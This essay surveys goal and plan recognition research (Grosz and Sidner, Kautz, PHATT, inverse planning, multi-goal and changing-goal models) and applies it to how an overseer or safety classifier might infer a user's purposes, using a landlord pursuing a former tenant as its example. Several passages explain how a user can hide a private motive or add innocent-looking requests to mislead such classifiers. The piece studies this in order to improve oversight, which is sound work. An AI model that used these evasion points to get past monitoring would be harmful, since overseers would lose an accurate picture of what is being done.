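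Some remarks serve none of the purposes on the stack. In one example, a speaker says that John came by and left the groceries, tells some children to stop what they are doing, and then continues, "and I put them away after he left". The order to the children has its own hierarchy. It is connected to the story only because its focus space sits briefly on top of the story's, and once that space is gone, "them" can only mean the groceries. A digression also has its own hierarchy, but it carries over something from the earlier discussion, as when talking about Bill's job reminds someone that he came to dinner last week. In a flashback, the speaker goes back to something he realizes he should have covered earlier and then resumes, and both parts belong to the same hierarchy.

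The theory therefore allows unrelated requests to have separate roots, so a request for a spreadsheet formula and a birthday poem has two small trees. That answers an easy objection, but it also weakens the case for a single main purpose, because a designer who allows as many roots as a conversation needs is close to keeping a list of purposes.

Purposes that the user drops are harder to handle. Grosz and Sidner assume that a focus space normally leaves the stack only when the speaker has satisfied its purpose, which is why the speaker returns to the groceries after scolding the children. The landlord dropped his reference letter without satisfying its purpose, so a system that applied this rule literally would leave the letter on the stack for him to return to.

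### One purpose per segment

Grosz and Sidner assume that each segment has a single purpose because this lets them describe the basic theory more clearly, but they write that the assumption "will in the end prove too strong." Their closing list of open problems includes the effect of allowing a segment several purposes.

*A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (Lochbaum, 1998) develops the theory into a computational model in which the person who starts a segment intends the participants to form a shared plan for some action. To have a full shared plan, the participants must agree on how to do the action, each step must have someone who intends to do it and can, and everyone must be committed to the others' success. In most conversations, only some of these conditions are met at the start, and the participants establish the rest as they talk. One purpose dominates another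 if completing the plan for the second would supply something that the plan for the first still needs.

When one purpose sits under another, a system can look for how the lower one serves the higher. In one of Lochbaum's examples, a user is adding a concept to a diagram on a screen. She says it won't fit below an existing concept and asks the system to move that one up. Her main purpose is to add the new concept, and the move would make room for it. A system that missed this connection might clear the whole screen, which would make plenty of space but remove the existing concept she needs to see.

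In Lochbaum's model, a listener first works out what the speaker intends them to do together, then decides whether to adopt a similar intention. An assistant built this way could understand exactly how a request fits into the user's plan and still refuse it.

The model still assumes that each segment has one purpose, however, which Grosz and Sidner expected to prove false. That purpose is now an intention to share a plan. The procedure for explaining new requests also follows one hypothesis at a time. It picks a way of doing the task from those the system knows, and tries another when a request doesn't fit. In Lochbaum's walk-through of the diagram example, the system starts by assuming that the user wants to delete something, and switches to adding when she mentions the lack of room. This is sensible for a cooperative assistant, but if every request in a harmful plan also fits an innocent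 one, an overseer using the same procedure might start with the innocent plan and never have a reason to switch.

Harry Bunt's *Multifunctionality in dialogue* (2010) reports counts that bear on the assumption. Bunt notes that one utterance often does several things, because people in a conversation carry on several activities at once. If the landlord had said "Great, now draft a reference," he would have accepted the ledger and asked for a letter. To avoid counting two functions just because an utterance has two parts, Bunt divided a corpus of dialogues into units called functional segments. These still averaged between 1.8 and 3.5 functions each, depending on what counted as a function.

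These figures don't mean that people have two or three goals every time they speak. Accepting an answer is a communicative function, but a safety verdict will rarely depend on it. Grosz and Sidner's purposes also often belong to units larger than a single utterance. In one of their examples, a speaker asks for a trip to Palo Alto, says it will last two weeks, and refuses to fly with any airline but TWA. The three utterances do different things but share the purpose of getting a suitable trip arranged. Still, the counts make it harder to assume a single purpose, and a designer who wants to record only one needs a rule for deciding which of the things a user is doing matters most.

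### Purposes the user keeps private

Speakers intend their listeners to recognize a discourse purpose or a segment purpose, and the purpose achieves its effect partly because the listener recognizes it. Grosz and Sidner compare a compliment, which works only if the listener sees that it is one, with a shout of "boo", which can frighten people who don't know what the shouter intended. They use "private" for intentions that a speaker doesn't mean others to recognize. A private intention may be the main motive for a conversation, but on their account it can't be the discourse purpose.

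That is reasonable in a theory of how people understand one another. The assistant can follow the landlord's request for a letter to the employer without knowing whether he hopes to embarrass his former tenant. For a safety classifier, though, his wish to embarrass her may be the most important fact about the conversation, and a hierarchy that was correct by Grosz and Sidner's standards could leave it out.

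An overseer also gets less help than a listener does. In a footnote, Lochbaum distinguishes collaborative conversation from "keyhole recognition", in which one agent watches another without the other's knowledge. People who don't know they're being watched don't arrange their actions to make their motives clear. Users of an AI assistant are somewhere in between, since they want the assistant to understand their requests. But if a user wants to deceive the assistant, the purposes that are easiest to recognize may be misleading.

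Hobbs points out that a hearer has no direct access to a speaker's plan and can only form a belief about it from background knowledge and the speaker's words. Many hearers also have interests of their own. A doctor fits a patient's story into a diagnostic framework, and a spy may care only about the technical detail in a technician's offhand remark. Similarly, a safety classifier's task is to assess harm, and the purposes the user makes plain are only part of the evidence.

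A private motive can even change the shape of the tree. Moore and Pollack (1992), in *A Problem for RST*, imagine a speaker who tells someone to come home by 5:00, adding that they can then go to the hardware store before it closes and that way finish the bookshelves tonight. Going by the sentences alone, coming home is a condition for going to the store, and the two together are a condition for finishing the shelves, so finishing the shelves is the main point. But if the speaker is secretly planning a surprise party, the main point is to get the other person home by 5:00, and the store and the shelves are mentioned only as reasons to come. The first analysis groups coming home with the store, whereas the second groups the store with the shelves, so changing the labels on one tree can't turn it into the other.

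Moore and Pollack used this example to criticize the assumption in Rhetorical Structure Theory that a single relation between neighboring parts of a text is primary. They conclude that any adequate theory has to keep both analyses, and they credit Grosz and Sidner with recognizing earlier that parts of a conversation relate on several levels. The objection therefore applies mainly to a designer who stores only one tree. Keeping both trees still wouldn't reveal the secret, because the party appears in neither.

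It does help to see what happens when the stated reason disappears. Suppose the listener replies that there is no need to go to the store because he has borrowed a saw. A speaker who only wanted to get to the store will say that the usual time is fine. One who is planning a party will still ask him to come home by 5:00, and may give a new reason, such as a coming storm. An overseer could sometimes use the same test. If the tenant paid the $900 and the landlord still wanted to write to her employer, recovering the debt was probably not his only purpose. Most conversations won't include such a test, and a classifier that sees one message at a time would miss it even when they do.

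### A tree for the landlord

With the debt at the top, four of the landlord's five requests fit into a tree:

- Recover the $900.
  - Send the tenant a demand (request 3).
    - Make a rent ledger (request 1).
  - Write to her employer about the debt (request 5).
    - Find out where she works (request 4).

This tree is more useful than the sentence "The user wants to recover $900 from a former tenant". The purpose directly above request 4 shows which of its possible uses the landlord has in mind. If the operator's policy forbids disclosing a debt to an employer, the assistant can refuse the whole lower branch and still help with the ledger and the demand. But when the landlord makes request 4, he hasn't yet made request 5, so the assistant can place only recovering the debt above it, and that purpose is compatible with a legitimate use.

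The same requests also fit a tree with a different top, in which the landlord mainly wants to make trouble for the tenant at work and uses the debt as a reason to write. If he wants both the trouble and the money, the letter belongs under two purposes. Grosz and Sidner allow for this because they require only that dominance put purposes in a partial order, though the flywheel example happens to form a tree. But a designer who lets a request fall under two purposes can no longer count on finding one main purpose by following the branches upward.

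Request 2, the reference letter, is harder to place. If it was just a favor to the tenant, it goes in a separate tree under the rule for dominance. If it was a friendly gesture meant to get her to pay, it belongs under the debt, but the landlord never told the assistant that. A designer who insists on a single tree without knowing which is true needs a root that covers both, and "Deal with a former tenant" is about as specific as that root can be.

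The root "deal with a former tenant" is almost useless for reaching a verdict, because it fits both a landlord who writes a kind reference and returns the deposit and one who sends threats. It is also doubtful that it describes a purpose. If someone asked the landlord why he wanted a reference letter, "to deal with a former tenant" would be an odd answer, because it names the subject of the conversation rather than a result he wants. A designer can always find a common root by making it vaguer, just as a writer can always turn a list into one sentence by adding "and", but a root as vague as "get help with some things" covers every conversation.

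The lower branches can still show that one purpose serves another, which an unranked list leaves out. If the landlord is using the reference as leverage, it sits under the debt, whereas two independent aims would give two trees. But the reference would sit in the same place if he hoped a kind letter would encourage his tenant to pay. Dominance records that one purpose serves another but not how, so a reviewer who saw only the tree couldn't tell whether he was making a friendly gesture or withholding the letter until she paid.

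## The case for several goals at once

A goal hierarchy requires an overseer to decide which purpose comes first, and in the landlord's case the overseer may have no way of knowing. A goal set avoids that decision because it lists the goals a user holds at the same time without ranking any as the main one. The set "Recover the debt; make trouble for the tenant at work" can be correct whichever goal the landlord cares about more. A goal set also suits unrelated requests, such as a spreadsheet formula and a birthday poem.

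A set of goals is useful only if an observer can infer it. Researchers have studied this problem for decades as plan recognition, which means using an agent's observed actions to infer its goals and the steps it takes to pursue them. Goal recognition is the narrower task of inferring only the goals. When the agent is a person using an AI assistant, the observed actions are mostly requests.

### Plan libraries and the fewest plans

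Early methods relied on a plan library, a collection of recipes for reaching goals. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) includes a small one for a space station, where an operator may want more power, more oxygen or a higher temperature. She can get more power either by generating it or by using less, but she must complete every step of the method she chooses. To use less power, she opens an access panel and then shuts off two experiments in either order. Some actions appear in several recipes. Opening panel 1 and starting generator B are the only steps in generating power, and they are also the first two of the three steps in generating oxygen.

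The observer works backward from actions to recipes and usually finds more than one set that fits. In a 1986 article, Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed choosing the explanation with the fewest top-level plans, meaning plans that aren't steps in a larger plan. If several explanations tie, the observer concludes only what they have in common.

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, illustrates the rule with a person who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. In the plan library, hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a check involves only going to the bank. Hunting and cashing a check would together explain both actions, but robbery explains them with one plan, so the rule selects robbery.

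Kautz's reason is that we can reasonably assume all the observations belong to the same plan unless we know otherwise. Without some such assumption, an observer could always suppose that each action began a new plan, and no action would help explain another. The observer can also easily give up the assumption. If the observer learns that the person isn't robbing the bank, the smallest remaining explanation has two plans, hunting and cashing a check.

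But as Kautz notes, someone may cash a check on the way to a hunting trip, and such people are surely much more common than bank robbers. The rule counts plans and ignores how common each one is. Suppose that on a given day one person in 100 goes hunting, one in 10 cashes a check and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing checks are independent, one person in 1,000 does both, so the two-plan explanation starts out a thousand times as likely as robbery. Goldman and colleagues describe the usual remedy of weighing explanations by their probability. Two common plans can then beat one rare one, though the method still favors fewer plans when all plans are equally likely, because each additional plan multiplies the probability by another number below 1.

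A safety classifier that favored explanations with the fewest plans could make both kinds of error. It might flag the hunter as a possible robber and refuse to help him. In the landlord's case, recovering the debt would explain the ledger, the demand, the search for the employer and the letter to her, so the classifier would miss the possibility that he also wants to make trouble.

The rule also depends on what counts as a top-level plan. Kautz admits that top-level plans may be hard to define, and that "stay alive" is perhaps the only one. If a plan library had that at the top, everything anyone did would come under a single goal. The landlord's root, "deal with a former tenant", has the same problem.

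### Agents that carry out several plans at once

In Goldman and colleagues' model of how an agent acts, the agent first chooses one or more goals and a method for each. These choices determine which actions are pending, meaning ready to be done. The agent picks one pending action and does it. That action then leaves the pending set, and any actions that were waiting for it enter. The agent repeats this until the plans are finished. Plans for different goals can interleave because their next steps are all in the same pending set.

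An observer uses the model in reverse, working out how probable each set of goals and methods is among those that could have produced the observed actions. Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature. If nobody checks the temperature idly, she certainly wants to raise it. The model also gives probabilities of about 0.66 each that she wants more power and that she wants more oxygen. The three probabilities can add up to more than 1 because she can have all three goals at once.

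A smaller example of theirs, in which two plans share a first step and then diverge, shows where such numbers come from. In the landlord's case, the shared step could be the ledger, which he might follow with a demand for payment if he wants to collect the debt or a letter if he wants to give a reference. If each goal has an even chance beforehand, then after the ledger he is equally likely to want only the debt, only the reference, or both. Each goal appears in two of these three possibilities, so each has a probability of 2/3.

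Suppose he next asks for the demand. This rules out his wanting only the reference. If he wanted only the debt, the demand was the one thing left to ask for, but if he wanted both, he could equally well have asked for the letter. "Both" is therefore half as likely as "only the debt", and the probability that he wants to give a reference falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The observer has less reason to suspect a second goal because the demand provides another explanation for the ledger, even though it doesn't conflict with the reference.

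The result would be different if the assistant had drafted the demand without being asked. In the model, an action the observing system takes on the agent's behalf is not evidence about the agent's goals, so both probabilities would stay at 2/3. AI assistants often offer to do the next thing, so an overseer reading a transcript should be careful not to attribute the assistant's ideas to the user.

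The model also uses what the agent hasn't done as evidence. After the operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B, power and oxygen each have a probability of 0.64. If she then spends two steps on the temperature and still hasn't started the oxygen generator, oxygen falls to 0.31 and power rises to 0.83. Goldman and colleagues say that earlier systems couldn't reason this way because they had no way to represent that an action hadn't happened yet. This kind of evidence is weaker in a conversation, since a user can do a step elsewhere; the landlord, for example, might write the reference himself.

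People also do things without any further goal. Operators with nothing else to do glance at the temperature, and if they do this often, a single check is weak evidence that they want to change it. The model allows for this by letting an action count as its own goal. An overseer of an AI assistant would need something similar, because people ask many questions out of curiosity.

### The cost of considering every explanation

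Geib and Goldman (2009), in *A probabilistic plan recognition algorithm based on plan tree grammars*, developed this approach into an algorithm called PHATT. As Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries*, PHATT builds an explanation for each way a known goal could begin with the first action, and leaves the later steps open. For each further action, it tries both to continue an existing plan in each explanation and to start a new one. Each way that works produces a new explanation, and PHATT drops explanations that can't accommodate the action. An explanation can therefore contain any number of plans.

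To find the probability of a goal *g*, the algorithm adds up the explanations that include it and divides by the total for all explanations:

P(*g* | *O*) = Σ P(*e*, *O*) over explanations *e* that contain *g* / Σ P(*e*, *O*) over all explanations *e*,

where *O* is the sequence of observed actions. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, calculate the probability of one explanation as a product. They multiply the prior probabilities of its goals by the probabilities of the agent's choices of method and, for each observed action, by the chance that the agent would pick it over the other things it could have done next.

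Geib and colleagues want a recognizer to handle someone who is looking after a small child, doing laundry and cleaning the kitchen all at once. This is difficult because the person's actions can have many possible explanations. They timed the recognizer PHATT against Yappr, a variant that saves work by storing only the unfinished parts of each plan. The library had 100 goals, and each test was a sequence of nine actions that served one of them. The average times varied greatly with how strictly the plans in the library ordered their steps.

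| Order of steps within a recipe | PHATT | Yappr |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has a fixed place | 41 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| One step must come first | 19 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| One step must come last | 193 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Any order | No answer after several minutes | 15.7 seconds |

A modern computer would be much faster, but the pattern would remain, because more explanations are possible when an agent can do the steps in any order. *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (Geib, 2004) analyzes the difficulty of the problem by how many explanations a complete algorithm has to consider. Conversations are probably among the harder cases. The landlord, for example, could have asked for the ledger, the demand and the employer's name in almost any order.

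Grouping the actions is much of the difficulty. Five requests can be divided into groups in 52 ways, and ten requests in 115,975. Not every grouping will make sense, but Kautz warns that the number of consistent ones can still grow exponentially. He suggests assuming that each new action continues the most recently active plan that it fits, which keeps the number of groupings roughly proportional to the number of actions. Grosz and Sidner's stack has a similar effect. Kautz's shortcut is reasonable for someone who finishes one thing before starting the next, but for the parent doing laundry it may attach an action to the wrong goal. An overseer with only one grouping would then have no alternative to consider.

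PHATT is also limited because, according to Mirsky and colleagues, each action in an explanation belongs to exactly one plan. The earlier model of Goldman and colleagues lets the operator open panel 1 for both power and oxygen. In the landlord's case, PHATT would have to assign the ledger to either the debt or the reference. If it assigned the ledger to the debt, it would treat a second ledger for the reference as a step still to come, even though one ledger would do for both.

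### Goal recognition as planning

Even a fast algorithm can recognize only the plans in its library. That may be acceptable on a space station, but nobody could write down every plan behind the requests people make to an AI assistant. In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner introduced a method that doesn't need a plan library. It needs a description of the available actions and their effects, and a planner, which is a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. In their method, a goal explains the observed actions if some optimal plan for it includes them.

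An all-or-nothing test like this rejects anyone who takes a slightly inefficient route. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with probabilities. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) gives their definition of the problem as a tuple

*T* = ⟨*P*, 𝒢, *O*, Pr⟩,

where *P* describes the possible actions and the starting situation, 𝒢 is the set of possible goals, *O* is the sequence of observed actions, and Pr gives the prior probability of each goal. The solution is a probability for every goal in 𝒢.

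For each goal *G*, the planner solves two problems. It finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations, *c*(*G*, *O*), and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't, *c*(*G*, ¬*O*). The difference between them determines how well the goal explains the observations:

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*β*[*c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*, ¬*O*)])).

The constant *β* is positive, and a larger value means that we expect the agent to be stricter about choosing cheap plans. Bayes' rule then combines this with the prior:

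P(*G* | *O*) = P(*O* | *G*) Pr(*G*) / Σ P(*O* | *G*′) Pr(*G*′), summed over all *G*′ in 𝒢.

Suppose a woman who is going to either the bakery or the station turns into a side street. The bakery is five minutes away by that street and eight by any other route. The station is seven minutes away by that street and five by the main road. With *β* = 1, the probability that she makes this turn is 0.95 if she wants the bakery and 0.12 if she wants the station. If the two destinations were equally likely before the turn, the probability that she is going to the bakery is now 0.89.

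Applying this directly to conversations would be hard because someone would have to describe in a formal language what each request does and how much effort it takes. Comparing effort also works best when actions take enough of it that people avoid the useless ones. A walker usually won't go three minutes out of her way for no reason, but a user can ask an assistant for a letter he doesn't need by typing a few words.

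### The assumption of one correct hypothesis

Definitions of goal recognition usually assume that exactly one member of 𝒢 is correct. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly, and *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) describes the ideal answer as a set containing only the correct hidden goal. Under this assumption, the probabilities of the goals must add up to 1, so evidence for one goal is also evidence against the others.

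Finding even one goal can be difficult. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested a leading goal recognizer on arrangements of lettered blocks and other standard tasks, using five different plans for each goal. They measured precision, the share of the recognizer's selected hypotheses that were correct. At the strictest setting, which gave credit only if it succeeded with all five plans, its precision averaged 93% when it was given every action, 54% with half of them and 13% with a tenth. It also tended to select a single hypothesis even when given very few of the actions. The first request in a conversation may be a similarly small part of what the user is going to do.

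The assumption of one correct hypothesis still allows for several goals, because a hypothesis can be a conjunction. For example, "Block D is on block R, and R is on A" combines two facts. A designer could likewise add "give a reference and recover the debt" to 𝒢 beside the two separate goals, without otherwise changing the standard method. But a planner normally looks for a situation in which the whole conjunction is true at once, which doesn't work if someone wants the lights on at eight and off at midnight.

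The number of conjunctions is a bigger problem. If a user may hold any combination of *n* goals, there are 2ⁿ possible goal sets, counting the empty one. Ten goals give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. A designer can reduce this a lot by limiting the size of the sets. With twenty goals and at most three held at once, 1,351 sets remain. An algorithm also doesn't have to score every hypothesis. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning...* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) addresses the related problem of watching several agents and inferring both who is on which team and what each team wants. Its search discards whole groups of hypotheses that can't beat the best one found so far. In a simulated world of blocks, it chose the same top hypothesis as an exhaustive search while constructing orders of magnitude fewer hypotheses.

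In *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*, Dann, Yao and colleagues (2023) define a multi-goal recognition problem whose correct answer is the complete set of the agent's current goals. They train one model of behavior per goal, because modeling every possible set of n goals would take 2ⁿ models. They measure how far the agent's recent actions depart from the behavior each model predicts, and report the best-fitting goal and any others whose fit is within a fixed margin of it.

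Dann and colleagues tested this in a simple computer game in which two players collect materials and make things. A player that inferred the other's goals scored 0.79 points more on average than one that ignored the other player, and only 0.20 less than one that was told the other's goals, which is a good result for a method that takes little computation. They point out that the inferred goals don't have to be right as long as they help predict the other player's next few moves. That may not be enough for an overseer, who may care most about a goal the user hasn't started on.

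One of their own examples shows how judging each goal separately can go wrong. The observed player wants to make an axe, a bed and a bridge. It first picks up a piece of iron, which axes and bridges require, and the recognizer then rates the bed as very unlikely. A bed doesn't need iron, but a player with three goals may pick up iron for the other two and still want a bed. The recognizer rates the bed as somewhat more likely later, when the player's movements start to fit that goal again.

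The method can also make the opposite mistake and report two goals when the player has only one. In this game, sticks and planks are both made from wood, so if a player has collected only wood so far, both goals may fit closely enough to be reported. The answer "stick and plank" looks the same whether the player has both goals or the observer can't tell which one the player has.

### Two goals, or doubt about one

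The difference is easier to see in a calculation. Suppose a landlord may want to give a tenant a reference, to recover a debt from her, or both. Beforehand, we think it 45% likely that he wants only the reference, 45% likely that he wants only the debt, and 10% likely that he wants both. He then asks for a reference letter and for a payment demand, and withdraws neither. (If he had dropped the letter, we would need a further hypothesis in which one goal replaces the other.)

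A landlord with only one of two goals has a 0.30 chance of making the request that serves it and a 0.01 chance of making the request that serves the other goal. A landlord with both goals divides his attention and has a 0.15 chance of making each request. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and we treat the two requests as independent given his goals.

| What he wants | Probability before | Chance of the two requests | Probability after |
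|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reference | 45% | 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0030 | 27% |
| Only the debt | 45% | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0030 | 27% |
| Both | 10% | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 45% |

The last column comes from multiplying each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.00135, 0.00135 and 0.00225, and dividing each product by their total, 0.00495. "Both" was by far the least likely possibility and is now the most likely, because under each of the others, one of the requests would have to be a fluke.

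A recognizer that allows only one goal doesn't have the third row, so it divides the probability equally between the first two, with 50% for the reference and 50% for the debt. The information is quite good, but the recognizer has no hypothesis that fits it, so the result looks as if there were too little information. More evidence of the same kind won't help. If the landlord makes another request of each kind, with the same chances as before, the probability of "both" rises to 86%, while the recognizer limited to one goal stays at 50/50.

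Limiting the recognizer to one goal can also change the verdict. Suppose the operator's policy allows references and demands for payment separately, but calls for a closer look when a landlord wants both for the same tenant, because he may be using one as leverage for the other. The recognizer assigns equal probability to the two goals, but either alone would be acceptable, so it can let the conversation through with high confidence. A designer who noticed the uncertainty might have the assistant ask the landlord which he wants, and he could truthfully answer that he wants both.

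The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If only 2% of landlords had both goals beforehand, and the rest were evenly divided, the probability of "both" after the two requests would be 13%. If landlords with a single goal made the other request 5% of the time and not 1%, it would be 14%. The calculation therefore doesn't show that two unlike requests usually mean two goals. It shows that an observer has to include the possibility before any amount of evidence can support it. (How well dialogue systems detect several intents in practice is a separate question.)

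### Users who know that someone is watching

Much of this research concerns keyhole recognition, which Lochbaum distinguished from collaborative conversation. Kautz, and Goldman and colleagues, contrast it with intended recognition, where the agent arranges its actions so that the observer can understand them. A user who explains that the reference is for a new apartment and that the debt is a separate matter is stating what the observer would otherwise have to infer. The likelihoods can then reflect his explanation as well as his requests, and two goals may be obvious from one message.

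A user who wants to mislead the observer is a different problem from both. He can do revealing steps elsewhere, so their absence proves little, and he can add requests just to look innocent. PHATT's full name, Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker, suggests that its developers had hostile agents in mind. A probabilistic recognizer can represent deception only if someone estimates how often deceivers make each request.

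The landlord calculation assumes a 0.01 chance that a landlord who wants only the debt asks for a reference letter. Suppose the chance is instead 0.15, because some of these landlords request a letter to make the conversation look friendly. The likelihood of the two requests together under "only the debt" is then 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045. The probability of "only the debt" rises to 85%, while "both" falls to 9% and "only the reference" to 6%.

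A landlord might equally well ask for the letter because he sincerely hopes a kind gesture will get the tenant to pay. He too wants only the debt, and he makes the same two requests. The higher figure for the letter, 85%, therefore includes both his honest attempt at persuasion and the deceiver's disguise, and the goal "recover the debt" is correct for both landlords.

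## The case for goals that change

The landlord's third message is hard to explain with any method that assumes a person's goals stay the same while an observer collects evidence about them. He asks for a demand for payment and drops the reference letter that he requested one message earlier. The simplest explanation is that he changed his mind, although an observer could instead treat one of the requests as a fluke or suppose that he wanted both things throughout. To consider a change of mind, the observer needs a record that allows goals to change.

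### How people interpret a change of direction

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) start *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as dropping off a letter, and moved on to the next thing. They turned each explanation into a model and tested which best matched people's judgments about a moving figure.

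All three models assume that the figure usually takes an efficient route to its goal, with some random error.

- In the fixed-goal model, the figure has one destination, and any detour is random error.
- In the changing-goal model, the destination may change after any step.
- In the subgoal model, the figure may have to pass through another point on the way to its destination.

Baker and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, in which the inferred goal is whatever the figure moved toward in its latest step.

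In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid with three marked destinations and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which destination the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach the same destination up to four times, then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

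| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The models gave similar results in the first experiment because most of the paths were easy to interpret. Paths that went around a wall with a gap were more informative. A dot heading for destination B would have gone through the gap, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest step fitted both equally well. The latest-step rule did not predict this. When the dot then moved clearly toward B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely because of the earlier detour. Only the changing-goal model closely matched people's judgments both before and after the turn.

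The second experiment separates the models more clearly, because the fixed-goal and subgoal models have to produce the same answer for every point on a path. But the task may have encouraged people to think of changing goals, because they had to judge the goal at one particular moment and had read in the instructions that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues acknowledge both points.

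In the third experiment, the changing-goal model did badly because it treated each detour as a change of mind and so predicted more changes of mind. People inferred a subgoal when the detour was long, and when the dot passed through the same point from several starting places. An observer could look for the same kind of evidence about the landlord. If, for tenant after tenant, he asks for a friendly letter and then replaces it with a demand, the letter is probably part of how he collects debts.

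Neither the changing-goals model nor the subgoals model matched people's judgments in every setting. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments was also the one that best explained all the paths they had seen, which suggests that people choose the kind of explanation as well as the particular goal. The experiments can't show how often people attribute goals correctly, because the experimenters drew the paths and the dots had no goals.

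### Updating when a goal may switch

An earlier paper, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, gives the rule for updating beliefs about a goal that may switch. Suppose there are *k* possible goals and a chance *γ* that the person switches between one step and the next. The person keeps the same goal with probability 1 − *γ* and moves to each of the others with probability *γ*/(*k* − 1). If we use messages instead of steps, and write *m*ₜ for message *t* and *g*ₜ for the goal behind it, the rule is

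P(*g*ₜ | *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ) ∝ P(*m*ₜ | *g*ₜ) × Σ P(*g*ₜ | *g*ₜ₋₁) P(*g*ₜ₋₁ | *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ₋₁),

summed over all possible values of *g*ₜ₋₁. This is Bayes' rule with one extra step. Before using the new message, the observer moves a little probability from each goal to the others, in case the person has switched.

We can apply this to the landlord's second and third messages. Suppose he wants either to give a reference or to recover the debt, and the two start out equally likely. As before, he has a 0.30 chance of making the request that serves his goal and a 0.01 chance of making the other one. The chance that his goal switches between messages is 0.1.

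| Stage | Reference | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Before message 2 | 50% | 50% |
| After message 2, the reference letter | 97% | 3% |
| After allowing for a switch | 87% | 13% |
| After message 3, the demand | 19% | 81% |

A fixed-goal observer would leave out the third row and return to 50% for each goal, even though the landlord has just asked for the money.

The difference grows as the conversation gets longer. Suppose the landlord had made five requests about the reference before his first demand. For a fixed-goal observer, the odds against the debt would still be 810,000 to 1 after that demand, and it would take four more demands to make them even. Under the switching rule, which gives old evidence less weight because the goal may have changed since, the probability of the debt would be about 78% after the first demand.

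How much less the earlier message counts depends on *γ*, the chance of a switch. If *γ* were 0.01, the probability of the debt after message 3 would be 57%. If it were 0.5, the probability would be 97%, and the earlier message would have no effect, as with the rule that uses only the latest step. A designer therefore needs some idea of how often real users change their aims, which is a separate empirical question.

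Given both messages, the same model can also estimate whether the landlord's goal changed. It gives a 62% chance that he wanted to give a reference and then switched to the debt, a 19% chance that he wanted the money all along, and a 19% chance that he wanted to give a reference throughout. The last figure seems far too high for someone who has just dropped the letter, because the calculation uses only what he asked for and doesn't account for his withdrawal of the letter.

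Another weakness is that the model allows only one goal at a time. If a user wants two things and alternates between them, the model will treat him as someone who keeps changing his mind. A designer can avoid this by letting the whole set of goals change, and by using what people say about the changes.

### When the task changes during a conversation

Users often announce a change, as the landlord did, so an AI assistant seldom has to infer one. But it does have to work out what stays the same. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested whether language models can do this.

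They represent a user's intent at turn *t* as

*I*ₜ = (*f*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *y*ₜ).

Here *f*ₜ is a function, meaning the task the user wants done, such as finding a restaurant. *C*ₜ is the set of its arguments, such as the city and the type of food, and *R*ₜ contains the arguments that the user has revealed so far. *y*ₜ is the correct answer. This intent can change in three ways:

- In a reveal, the user adds a detail, as when someone looking for a restaurant mentions that she is vegan.
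- In a revision, the user changes a detail, for example from New York to Brooklyn.
- In a switch, the user moves to another task and keeps some of the details, for example by going from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

Tack and colleagues built the conversations backward from test questions with known answers. A language model invented earlier details for the user to correct and earlier tasks for the user to leave behind. Each conversation ends with the user wanting exactly what the original question asked, so the original test's grader could score the final answer.

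OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of 200 grade-school math problems when each arrived in one message, but 80.5% after six transitions, two of each kind. Its accuracy also fell from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research and from 86% to 80% on software repair. All nine models in the study lost between 16 and 22 percentage points on math. The software results were less consistent. Three models fell to zero, but at least one of them, GPT 5.1, had often run out of tool calls, so its zero is weak evidence about whether it understood the user.

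Switches lowered math scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% with two reveals, 97.0% with two revisions and 87.5% with two switches. Length alone does not seem to explain the losses. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on math in four-turn conversations with one transition of each kind. It scored 87.5% when repeated earlier messages extended the conversations to seven turns, but 82.0% when the extra turns added more transitions. Letting GPT 5.1 reason before each reply did not help.

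In the test closest to an overseer's task, GPT 5.1 stated the user's current intent at the end of each turn. A separate judge model marked 98% of its statements correct in math conversations with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. The judge may have been strict, since GPT 5.1 reached the right final answer in 87% of the conversations with two switches. Still, intent was clearly harder to track when the task switched than when only a detail was revised.

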